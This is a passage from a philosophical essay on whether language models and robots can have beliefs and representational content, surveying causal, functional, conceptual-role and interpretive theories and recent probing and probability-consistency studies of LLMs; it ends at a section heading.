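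The monkeys do not interpret each other in Davidson's sense. The theory also does not require two animals, because one part of a brain can produce a state that another part uses.

Functions also explain how a state can be false. Most of these philosophers hold that a thing's function is to do whatever led selection to favour things of its kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even when it is too damaged to secrete any. A state can likewise have the function of guiding behaviour towards cups while failing to do so. Besides biological evolution, Millikan allows for selection among ideas and customs as they spread, and other philosophers include learning.

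In the robot, the consumer of C is the pouring routine. Training kept that routine because it worked when there was a cup under the spout. So C represents a cup, and it is false when there is only a bowl. Millikan's theory also gives a plausible solution to the distance problem, because the pouring succeeded thanks to a cup that held the tea, not a pattern of light.

Critics reply that functions are less definite than this suggests. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that respond to dogs and make the rabbits freeze, and these rabbits leave more offspring. The neurons also respond to anything else that looks like a dog, so evolution could be said to have favoured them for detecting anything that looks like a dog. Millikan and Karen Neander answered that only real dogs eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar then suggested that, by this reasoning, the neurons represent a certain sort of predator rather than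 dogs in particular. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* treats such indeterminacy as the main objection to the approach.

The objection is less damaging for the robot than it looks. C might represent a cup or a thing that will hold this much tea, but the shallow bowl is neither, so the robot made a mistake either way. A theory can therefore explain error without choosing a single English word for what a state represents.

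*Reading Mother Nature's Mind* describes Daniel Dennett's view that we discover functions in nature by interpreting it as though it had purposes, which always leaves the interpreter some freedom. If he is right, a theory that explains content by functions is less independent of Davidson's interpreter than Millikan hopes. But that freedom is limited, since nobody who knew how the robot was trained could sensibly say that C represents thunderstorms.

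### Fodor on which connections depend on which

Fodor wanted a theory without functions. His idea was that bowls switch C on only because cups do, whereas cups do not need any help from bowls. On his theory of asymmetric dependence, C means cup if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cups cause C.
2. If other things cause C, they do so only because cups cause it, and cups would cause it even if those other things did not.
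3. This dependence holds at the present time, and is not a matter of which connection came first.

Suppose engineers fit the robot with a better camera, so that bowls no longer switch C on but cups still do. If they instead change the robot so that it no longer responds to the look of a cup, it will stop responding to bowls too, because bowls switched C on only by looking like cups. So C means cup, and the response to the bowl is a mistake.

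The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate because food did so first, but we don't want to conclude that salivating means food. Because of this condition, what a state is about does not depend on the past in Fodor's theory, so Swampman's states could be about things even though he has no history.

However, the result depends on how we imagine breaking a connection. Suppose the engineers leave the robot alone, but manufacturers change the shape of every cup in the world. Cups no longer switch C on, but bowls seen from the side still do. The old pattern of light does too, and the connection with cups always depended on that pattern. For a robot with one camera that recognises one pattern, C therefore seems to mean the pattern. Adding senses creates a new problem. If sight, touch and sound can each switch C on separately, there may be no single connection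 on which all the others depend.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that electrodes could trigger a brain state whether or not anything else did. A power surge could trigger C in the same way, which breaks the second condition. One may also ask why bowls would trigger C only because cups do. The obvious explanation is that the robot mistakes bowls for cups, but that assumes C already means cup.

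*Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) raises a difficulty for all three theories. It seems possible that nothing in the world has the colours we see, in which case our experiences of colour would be wrong every time, and in the same way. This is hard to explain if a state gets its content from something it responds to, or from occasions when using it went well.

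According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no causal theory has won general agreement. That is a good reason to be cautious about any particular theory, but it does not show that Davidson was right about language. Adding a second speaker, as he did, does not single out one cause either, as Ludwig's example of the television viewers shows. Millikan's theory handles the bowl example best because it explains why the spilled tea matters.

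### The Chinese room

John Searle thought that even a robot with the right causal connections might understand nothing. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it.

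Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which shapes to hand out in response to others. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the shapes he hands out answers. With practice, he follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, since he has everything that a computer running this program has.

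Some critics replied that Searle is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He argued that he would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

The robot reply is more relevant to causal theories. According to this reply, a computer in a room may understand nothing, but it would understand if it were in a robot that could see through a camera, walk about and hammer nails. Searle noted that defenders of this reply already concede his main point, because they add causal relations with the world to the program. He also argued that the addition makes no difference. He imagined the room inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this and still only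 matches shapes, so in his view the robot would have no states that were about anything.

A causal theorist can agree that Searle would not know that one of the symbols occurs when there is a cup in front of the camera, and still reject his argument. The theory is about what the robot's states represent, and it doesn't require anyone inside the robot to know what they represent. Similarly, a cook can think about a cup even though the nerve cells in her brain know nothing about cups. Memorising the rulebook would not help Searle this time, because the camera would still be outside his head and the system connected to cups would still include more than him.

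Searle held that brains produce thought through their biological powers. He allowed that other materials might have the same powers, and admitted that if a robot behaved enough like a person, we could not resist crediting it with a mind until we learned how it worked. But he did not say which powers matter, so his view gives us no way to test whether a robot made of other materials can think. His thought experiment is a good argument that a program by itself is not enough for thought, but a much weaker argument that a program with the right connections to the world isn't enough.

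### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), restated Searle's objection as a problem for people who build machines. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more words the person doesn't understand. Someone who already spoke another language might eventually work it out, as people have deciphered ancient scripts. Harnad thought this would be impossible for someone with no first language, and that a machine with nothing but symbols is in the same position. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could mean something to the machine itself and not only to the people who read them.

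His remedy has three stages:

- The machine forms iconic representations, which are copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. By comparing these it can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are.
- It forms categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them, such as donkeys. These let it attach the name "horse" to the right animals.
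- It combines names into descriptions. If it can already identify horses and stripes, it can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another from examples, with feedback about the correct names. Davidson might say that this still requires a teacher, since someone has to supply the names. But a robot that confuses bowls with cups can also learn the difference from spilling tea. It needs a teacher only to learn what English speakers call bowls and cups.

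The remedy does not solve the problem of error. The network learns to distinguish cups from the other objects it has been trained on, so if those were all plates, it may well classify a bowl as a cup. Harnad called such learning provisional. He did not explain why the response to the bowl would be an error rather than evidence that the robot's category includes some bowls, so his account needs to be combined with something like Millikan's.

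Harnad later argued for a more demanding version of Turing's test. In *The Annotation Game* (2008), he distinguished a machine that could pass for a human pen pal from a robot that could also do whatever people can do with their senses and bodies. The pen pal might talk well about almost anything, but it could not go outside and find out whether the moon is visible tonight. Harnad thought our ability to use words may depend on these sensory and bodily abilities.

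### Does the kitchen robot have a thought?

Dretske would say that what C represents depends partly on how the robot came to have it. If engineers wrote every connection by hand, C has only the function they gave it, like the doorbell. If the robot learned by trial and error, C has acquired a function of its own. The engineers still arranged the training, but shepherds also chose which dogs to breed, and nobody thinks a sheepdog's eyes represent sheep only because the shepherds wanted them to. On Millikan's theory, the history of the pouring routine also matters. On Fodor's theory, the history is irrelevant, and a robot with a single camera probably represents a pattern of light.

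Searle would deny that C represents anything at all. He scorned John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, for writing that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle took it as a starting point that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument. But he also gave a useful list of what beliefs can be like, including strong, weak, nervous, dogmatic and superstitious, whereas C can only be on or off.

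Harnad gives a better reason to hesitate. A machine that says "horse" whenever it sees a horse has not said "This is a horse", because it has not shown that it has mastered "this", "a" or "is". He says its names are "just an inert taxonomy" until it can combine them into statements. C has the same limitation, since the robot cannot combine it with anything to represent that the cup is cracked, or that there is no cup.

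It is also unclear whether C is purely descriptive. It only ever starts the pouring, so it is as much an instruction to pour as a report that there is a cup. Millikan called states like this pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A person who believes there is a cup on the table can act on that belief by drinking from the cup, washing it or keeping it away from a toddler, depending on what she wants. C would be more like her belief if the robot could use it for several purposes and could remember the cup after the lights went out.

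So the simple robot probably represents cups, and can be wrong about them, without having a thought about them. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) similarly argues that Dretske's functions do not fully account for the kind of content that beliefs have. A causal theorist can accept this and still reject Davidson's holism by saying that causes and functions determine what a state is about, while its connections to other states make it a belief. That would also explain why the person in Davidson's example needs other beliefs to wonder whether a gun is loaded.

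On this view a thinker needs some other states, but they need not include the concept of belief or be in words. No exact number of these states marks the point at which a robot starts to think. Malcolm's dog is well past any reasonable threshold, since its idea of where the cat went can lead it to run, wait, bark up the tree and, when nothing comes down, look somewhere else.

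## Accounts that do not require causal contact with the world

The kitchen robot's inner state could be about cups because cups had helped to shape it. But people also think about things that have never affected them, such as the number two and perpetual motion machines. These thoughts can still be true or false. It is true that two is even, and false that anyone has built a perpetual motion machine. Some philosophers therefore hold that a thought gets all or much of its content from its relations to the thinker's other thoughts. Others hold that having beliefs means being disposed to behave in certain ways, or being something whose behaviour we can predict by crediting it with beliefs. On these views, a system might have a belief about kettles even if no kettle had ever affected it.

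### What a state does among other states

The conceptual role of a word or inner state is the part it plays in inference, perception and action. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compared it to the culinary role of herring, which includes only those causes and effects of herring related to human meals, and so excludes a herring's amusing a penguin. Similarly, a word's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter to reasoning and deciding.

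Logical words are the easiest case. Suppose a computer stores the line "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". If it also stores "Felix is a cat", it tends to add "Felix is an animal". If it stores "Felix is not an animal", it tends to add "Felix is not a cat". When it has to determine whether Felix is an animal, it checks whether he is a cat. An arrow that works like this means "if … then", and the computer doesn't need causal contact with anything in the world for the arrow to mean that.

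"Cat" is harder because, Block says, it would mean the same as "dog" if only inferences that follow from a definition counted. Counting more inferences brings back the worry about Ann, Ben and the oaks, so he suggests that meanings are more or less similar rather than simply the same or different.

Block did not think that conceptual role determines what a word refers to. He imagined that he and his double on Twin Earth both have their trousers on fire, think "Water, thank God, puts out fires", and jump into the nearest pool. The word "water" has the same role in both heads, and that role explains both jumps, although the two men are thinking about different liquids. Block called what they share narrow meaning, and he relied on a second factor, such as a causal theory of reference, to explain which liquid each man has in mind.

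A descriptive thought needs this second factor because its truth depends on what it is about. Suppose a teenager on Earth and her double on Twin Earth both think "Michael Jackson struts", but the singer on Twin Earth can't strut and uses a stuntman. The teenager's thought is true and her double's is false, although everything in their heads is the same.

In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport holds that the inner factor is enough to explain understanding. His example is Cassie, a computer program whose beliefs are a network of linked nodes. When a speaker called Oscar tells Cassie that something is round, Cassie creates a node for the thing and links it to the node for "round". If Cassie then learns that round things have curved surfaces, it adds another link to the "round" node. Rapaport holds that a node's meaning is its place in the whole network, and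 that Cassie understands English by working with these links. Only an onlooker like Oscar can compare Cassie's word "round" with round things, so Rapaport concludes that the comparison plays no part in Cassie's understanding.

Rapaport also answers Searle this way. We often understand something new in terms of something familiar, but this has to stop somewhere. Harnad thought it stops at the senses, while Rapaport thinks it stops at a system of symbols that we understand just by being practised in using it. He describes a patient who carries a message from a doctor to a dentist. The patient doesn't understand the message because he can't link it to anything else he knows, whereas the dentist can. But the dentist has also seen many teeth, so the example shows that links matter without showing that they are enough.

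Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied conceptual role theory to language models in "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022). They argued that meaning depends on how a system's inner states relate to each other, so we have to examine those states to tell whether a model has it, and can't tell from its architecture, its training text or the fact that it was trained to predict words. They thought language models probably capture important aspects of meaning.

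### Three objects and one relation

An object's relations to other objects can sometimes identify it without anyone pointing at it. Rapaport mentions an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who imagined a railway map with no names, only dots for stations and lines for the tracks between them. A traveller could identify the busiest junction as the dot with the most lines. If two dots had equally many, she could compare their neighbours. In a large, irregular network, every station would probably have a description that fits only that station.

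However, the traveller already knows that the lines stand for railway tracks. The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 how much this kind of knowledge matters. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations in it but not what those relations are. Newman replied that we can find any given structure in any collection that has enough things in it.

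Suppose a system accepts three sentences and rejects their reverses, such as "Ben is taller than Ann":

- Ann is taller than Ben.
- Ben is taller than Carl.
- Ann is taller than Carl.

Suppose also that the words have no meaning except their place in this pattern. We can then let "Ann" stand for a stone, "Ben" for a spoon, and "Carl" for a shoe. "Is taller than" can stand for a relation that the stone has to the spoon, the spoon has to the shoe, and the stone has to the shoe. In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so we are free to make this one up. All three sentences are now true of these objects. If the sentences have no content beyond their structure, we learn from them only that at least three things exist.

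Putnam's permutation argument shows that the problem remains even if we insist that the sentences are about Ann, Ben and Carl. We can arrange the three people in a circle and move each name along by one, so that "Ann" names Ben, "Ben" names Carl and "Carl" names Ann. To compensate, we then reinterpret "x is taller than y" to mean that the person just before x in the circle has a greater height than the person just before y.

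| Sentence | Whom it is now about | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is taller than Ben | Ben and Carl | Ann's height is greater than Ben's |
| Ben is taller than Carl | Carl and Ann | Ben's height is greater than Carl's |
| Ann is taller than Carl | Ben and Ann | Ann's height is greater than Carl's |

Each sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as before, even if Carl grows, but its names now refer to the wrong people. Putnam proved that we can do this with a whole language. He described a reading of "A cat is on a mat" on which, in some situations, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet the sentence has the same truth value in every situation as it does on the ordinary reading. So even if a system accepted every true sentence and rejected every false one, that alone would not settle what its words refer to.

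Block can accept all this because he never expected conceptual role to settle reference. But it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks conceptual role alone can give a system thoughts about Ann.

### Ruling out the strange readings

David Lewis replied in the 1980s that some properties and relations are more natural than others. Being taller than something is a real relation, while the relation between the stone, the spoon and the shoe is only a list. Lewis held that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural candidates. This rules out the list, but "heavier than" and "older than" are about as natural as "taller than" and may fit the three sentences equally well. Naturalness therefore helps more with a large body of sentences, because few natural readings will fit them all.

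Another reply is to fix the meanings of a few words by other means and let the structure fix the rest. If "is taller than" has its usual meaning, and only Ann, Ben and Carl are in the room, then "Ann" must name the tallest of them, "Ben" the second tallest and "Carl" the shortest.

The obvious way to fix what a word refers to is through its causes. Putnam objected that a theory of what fixes reference only adds more sentences to interpret. If we add "a name refers to whatever causes people to use it", he can give "causes" a strange reading too. Lewis answered that causation itself restricts the readings, not a sentence about causation. This seems right, because causation does this whatever anyone means by "causes", just as a lock keeps a door shut whatever anyone means by "lock".

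If causes fix what words mean, some causal contact is required after all, though much less than Davidson required. Experience might also fix what some words mean, even for a thinker with no contact with anything outside itself, if the thinker can attach a word directly to a feeling it is having.

### A thinker without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that there could be a "pure thinker", one that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described something similar, a man created fully grown and floating in space, unable to see and with his limbs apart so that they can't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. But the man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers instead imagines a computer that has none and thinks only about arithmetic. It might judge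 that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a pure thinker, one that thinks without having any senses, and that such a thinker is therefore possible unless there is a hidden reason why it isn't. He considers several possible reasons. The concept of red may well depend on seeing, but the evidence that the concept of two depends on the senses is weak. Putnam's Twin Earth shows that thinking about water requires a connection with water, but nobody has a convincing Twin Earth story about "plus". Chalmers grants that there has probably never been a human pure thinker, because a baby with no senses would be unlikely to develop thought.

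A pure thinker could have the thoughts "I think" and "Something causes my thoughts", and could speculate about the laws of the world. It could not fully understand "red" or "loud", or think "that one" about something in front of it. It could think of water only by description, as the stuff with certain characteristics. Chalmers concludes that its thoughts about the outside world would be largely about structure.

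Newman's objection implies that such thoughts would have very little content if they used only logic and mathematics. But Chalmers also gives the pure thinker concepts of cause, law and thinking. With these it can think of "the thing that is causing this thought", and made-up relations don't fit that description. The disagreement is then whether anything could have the concept of a cause without ever having perceived one. Chalmers sees no obstacle to this, but Davidson would say that a solitary thinker has no idea of error and so has no concepts at all.

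Chalmers's pure thinkers are conscious, but he doesn't claim that language models are conscious or that they think. He concludes only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent them from thinking, and notes that they receive text, whereas a pure thinker receives no input. He cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that a model trained on text about colours arranges them in nearly the same pattern as a model also trained on images. The text evidently contains much of the structure of colour. But Newman's point applies here too, since a matching pattern is not enough to make a particular position in it stand for red.

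Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, agree that thought does not require causal contact with an outside world, and add that such contact isn't enough for thought. In their view, a thinker must *treat* its sensory states as coming from outside and try to explain them with a model of the world, which a brain in a vat could do. They say that language models don't do this, even when they process images, because they don't treat text as something a person meant or images as having outside causes. They mention that models could describe a ball correctly but could not work out how a round object affects the stability of a stack. This shows that the models understood stacking badly, but it does not show that they treated nothing as coming from outside.

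### Dennett's intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physics. We can assume it will work as its designers intended, as we do with an alarm clock. Or we can treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. People use it when playing chess computers, because they can't trace the circuits but can predict that the computer will take an undefended queen.

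Dennett held that a system counts as a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is nothing more to being a believer. This doesn't make everything a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it wants to, but we would learn nothing new.

Dennett also denied that beliefs are a mere convenience. Suppose a woman answers the telephone and says, "Hello, dear. You're bringing the boss to dinner? Then pick up some wine." Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would need a vast amount of work to make the same prediction, and would be amazed that an ordinary listener could make it at all. Dennett concluded that there are real patterns in human behaviour that the Martian would miss.

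Davidson also thought that interpreters must find people largely rational, and neither he nor Dennett believed that a hidden fact in the brain could overrule the best interpretation. They disagreed about whether being interpretable is enough for having beliefs. Dennett thought it is. Davidson thought that a believer must also be an interpreter, because it needs the concept of belief and can get that concept only by communicating. Davidson could therefore say that someone who explains a missile's path by its beliefs is justified but wrong. Dennett thought there was no further fact for that person to be wrong about. He considered the missile a very simple case of a believer, Malcolm's dog a much better one, and people the best. He did think that language gives people something extra, which he called opinions, but he did not think that belief depends on language.

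They also disagree about the role of the past. Dennett didn't make a history of learning a condition for having beliefs, so by his test Swampman would have beliefs on his first day. He did allow that history can affect what a state is about. He thought that if a vending machine built for American quarters were moved to Panama and people there used it for local coins of the same size, its "accept" state would come to be about those coins.

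Davidson and Dennett both allowed for rival interpretations of the same person, but in different ways. Davidson compared equally good interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same facts in different numbers. Dennett thought that two interpretations could lead to different predictions about someone, each with its own errors, and that there might still be no fact about which one described her real beliefs.

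### Belief on the surface

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends the view that whether something has a belief depends entirely on "superficial" facts, such as how it is disposed to act and feel, and not on how its brain or program works. For example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair, though she may keep quiet if the friend is sensitive. On this view, having the belief is just having this pattern of dispositions, as being an extravert is just being disposed to act and feel as extraverts do.

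His argument for this rests partly on how we use the word "belief". Suppose your friends Trina and Jordan are alike in everything they would say, do and feel about dungarees, but something quite different is going on inside Jordan's head. You would want a word for what they have in common, and that word would be more useful than one that applied only to Trina.

Schwitzgebel includes feelings among the dispositions, so he thinks that something with no conscious experience would be at best a borderline believer. To avoid having to settle whether machines are conscious, he introduces "belief*", with an asterisk, for the same pattern without the feelings. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets roughly these conditions:

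- It consistently says so when someone asks.
- It often brings the fact up when it is relevant to something else.
- It rarely denies it, claims not to know it, or denies something that obviously follows from it.
- It draws conclusions from it together with its other beliefs*.
- It goes on doing all this unless it gets evidence that Paris is not the capital.

In March 2025 he judged that language models had enough stability for a belief* about Paris but not for beliefs* in general. He expects robots to make talk of beliefs* hard to avoid. If someone moves pills out of a drawer while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot later goes to that drawer and asks who moved them, he expects people to say that the robot thought the pills were there, and to forget the asterisk before long.

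### Starting from the answers

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) take it as a plain observation that if you ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and tells you. They argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a subject knows about it, and that whatever knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, they add, and actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

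Cappelen and Dever treat correct answers as evidence of belief, just as a knife in Jones's hand and a body at his feet are evidence that he is a murderer. A system that answers well should therefore count as a believer unless we find good evidence that it isn't one. This argument is not a theory of what belief consists in.

They support the observation by claiming that people detect minds correctly well over 99% of the time. Few people have ever mistaken a refrigerator for something that thinks. Even ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, didn't fool people for long. A company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to a program wrote "this is ridiculous" after it had sent him four sentences.

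But refrigerators don't talk, and people built up this record in a world where nearly everything that held a conversation was a person. The record therefore tells us little about a machine trained on people's conversations, which would sound like a believer whether or not it was one. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge the worry that we detect people rather than minds, and reply that we also recognise minds in fictional creatures with very different bodies. However, a reader can hardly be wrong about such a creature, because its author gave it a mind.

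Cappelen and Dever also reverse the grounding argument. Critics say that a system must be suitably connected to the world to talk about Paris, and that ChatGPT can't because it lacks that connection. Cappelen and Dever say that ChatGPT plainly does talk about Paris, so it must have whatever connection is needed, presumably through its training text. They point out that we are surer that people can talk about Paris than we are of any theory of reference. That is true of people, but the critics dispute whether it is true of ChatGPT.

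Meaningful words are also not always evidence of a matching belief. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a doctor who accidentally says something they did not mean. The words still have their usual English meaning, whatever the doctor was thinking.

### The lookup table

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Block described a machine that talks sensibly without reasoning. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. The machine would pass Turing's test, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster because the programmers had done all the thinking.

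Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if the judge had only 100 things to say at each of 50 turns, the table would need 100⁵⁰ entries, or 1 followed by 100 zeros, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, since he was attacking the claim that intelligence consists entirely in the right behaviour.

The lookup-table machine is a problem for Dennett, who has to say either that it has beliefs or that impossible machines don't matter. He preferred the second answer, because anything that can really hold such conversations must work more cleverly than a table. Schwitzgebel can say that the machine has beliefs* and that we don't know whether it feels anything. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that an input-output architecture like a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent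 mind, whatever inner structure supports it. That makes it hard to dismiss a machine merely because it looks up its answers. The machine is less of a problem for Cappelen and Dever, because evidence can be good even if it could be misleading.

Conceptual role theorists have the best answer to the case of a machine that looks up its replies in a table of stored conversations. When the machine types "Felix is an animal", it doesn't infer this from a stored sentence about cats, because the table links sentences only by their order in a conversation. A language model has far too few weights to store every conversation, so it must be doing something else, though what it does might still be nothing like inference.

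### Shanahan's pot of water

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything", because it only predicts sequences. Many readers took him to mean that such systems can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says he was writing about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", not about what belief is.

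Shanahan is content to say that a bare model encodes knowledge, but he finds it misleading to say that it has beliefs. It does nothing until a larger program uses it, and we learned to use the word "belief" for people and animals that act. A chatbot does behave, and he sees no harm in saying casually that it "thinks" you wrote a certain paper, much as Dennett would. He still wouldn't say without qualification that it has beliefs. If you ask a simple chatbot whether the pot over there is full of water, it can't go and look. For him, "belief" fits best where someone looks into the pot, finds out, and changes what they say and do. Adding images, tools and finally a body brings a system closer to this, and gradually reduces the need for caution in using the word.

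Cappelen and Dever reply that a chatbot can also find things out by being told. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn one at random. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. They answer the complaint that a chatbot can't check what it is told by saying that it can ask for more testimony.

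More testimony is little help if everyone is repeating the same mistake, and looking into the pot would settle the matter. But that concerns how well a chatbot can check its beliefs. A woman confined to bed can't look into the pot either, and she believes her husband when he says it is full. She has seen other pots, though, and a model trained only on text has not. Shanahan's example gives a good reason to be careful about what we say of chatbots, but it doesn't show that they have no beliefs, and he no longer wants to be read as saying that they have none.

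## Whether language models' beliefs hang together and allow for error

A chatbot that tells you the pot is full may have a belief about the pot, or it may only have produced a likely sentence. Davidson's first two conditions suggest ways to find out. If the chatbot has the belief, it should also have many related beliefs, such as that the pot will be heavy and that tipping it will wet the floor. It should also understand that the pot could be empty even though it believes the pot is full. Researchers have tested language models for both.

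### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Economists can find out how confident people are by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read every number in the network and change any of them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They set four standards for treating such a state as a belief:

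- **Accuracy:** on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, the state mostly marks true sentences as true.
- **Coherence:** the marks don't contradict each other, they stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and they extend to compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state marks truth on every subject, whether cities or numbers.
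- **Use:** the model relies on the state when it works out what to write.

A state can meet each standard to different degrees. Accuracy and coherence resemble the two parts of Davidson's principle of charity. Uniformity has no counterpart in Davidson. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it mainly on practical grounds, since without it nobody would know where in the network to look for the next belief. A person whose brain stored beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers in different ways would still have both kinds of belief.

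The usual tool for finding such states is a probe, a small separate program that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify sentences as true or false from the activations alone, and the probes did so with high accuracy. But their sentences included ones like "Penguins can fly" and no negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Those models are old, and the fault may have been in the probes. In a list of well-known facts, truth correlates with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe can detect one of those instead.

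Testing whether the model uses a state helps rule out such cases. Suppose researchers find the state that marks "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and change it to mark the sentence as false. If the model then advises someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was relying on that state.

Chalmers has the more ambitious aim of "thought logging", in which a program would list what an AI system believes and wants from moment to moment. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

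Some early work is a small step towards a thought log. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes on its activations to find which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations so that they represented a white piece on square e4 instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which went together. This let them recover whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. But these methods find only the kinds of propositions that researchers have decided to look for, and a thought log would also have to include ones that nobody expected.

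Davidson thought that no hidden inner fact could overrule the best interpretation of behaviour, so he could accept a probe only as support for a case already based on what the model says and does.

### A sure loss

One way to check whether a model's answers fit together is to ask it for probabilities. Suppose it says there is a 0.7 chance that the bakery is open and a 0.5 chance that the bakery is not open. Exactly one of these claims is true, so their probabilities should add up to one:

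P(A) + P(not A) = 1

The model's probabilities add up to 1.2. Anyone who bet on them would be certain to lose money. If you think there is a 0.7 chance that the bakery is open, 70p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it is open. By the same reasoning, 50p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it isn't. A bookmaker can sell you both:

| | Bakery open | Bakery not open |
|---|---|---|
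| Price of both tickets | £1.20 | £1.20 |
| Payment from the "open" ticket | £1.00 | nothing |
| Payment from the "not open" ticket | nothing | £1.00 |
| Result | 20p loss | 20p loss |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the two probabilities added up to less than one, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from you instead. The bets matter even for a model that never gambles, because they show that it has no single view about whether the bakery is open. Its answer to the direct question gives a probability of 0.7, but its answer to the negated question implies 0.5.

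A model's answers should be consistent with each other even when it gives them in different conversations. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about an agent that gives the probability of rain in one conversation and the probability of both rain and cold in another. The second probability must still be no higher than the first.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, put linked questions of this kind to the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. An item might be a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that it did not apply, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They turned off the model's step-by-step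 reasoning and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". The sum of the two probabilities in a pair differed from one by 0.293 on average. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the model rejected both the statement and its negation.

The model's probabilities were still too low when Li and colleagues replaced "not this label" with "either of the other two labels", so the word "not" doesn't fully explain the problem. But when they had the model write its probabilities as numbers, the average miss fell to 0.122. The model thus has at least two sets of probabilities that disagree, and it isn't obvious that either is what it believes. The probability of a next word is an especially doubtful guide, because it depends on wording as well as facts. For example, a model can be sure that a shop is shut and still divide its probability between "shut" and "closed".

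Not every model has these failures. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to one almost perfectly. Older models did much worse. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* reviews research reporting that the language models of a few years ago gave different answers to the same question in different contexts and struggled with negation in general.

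### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

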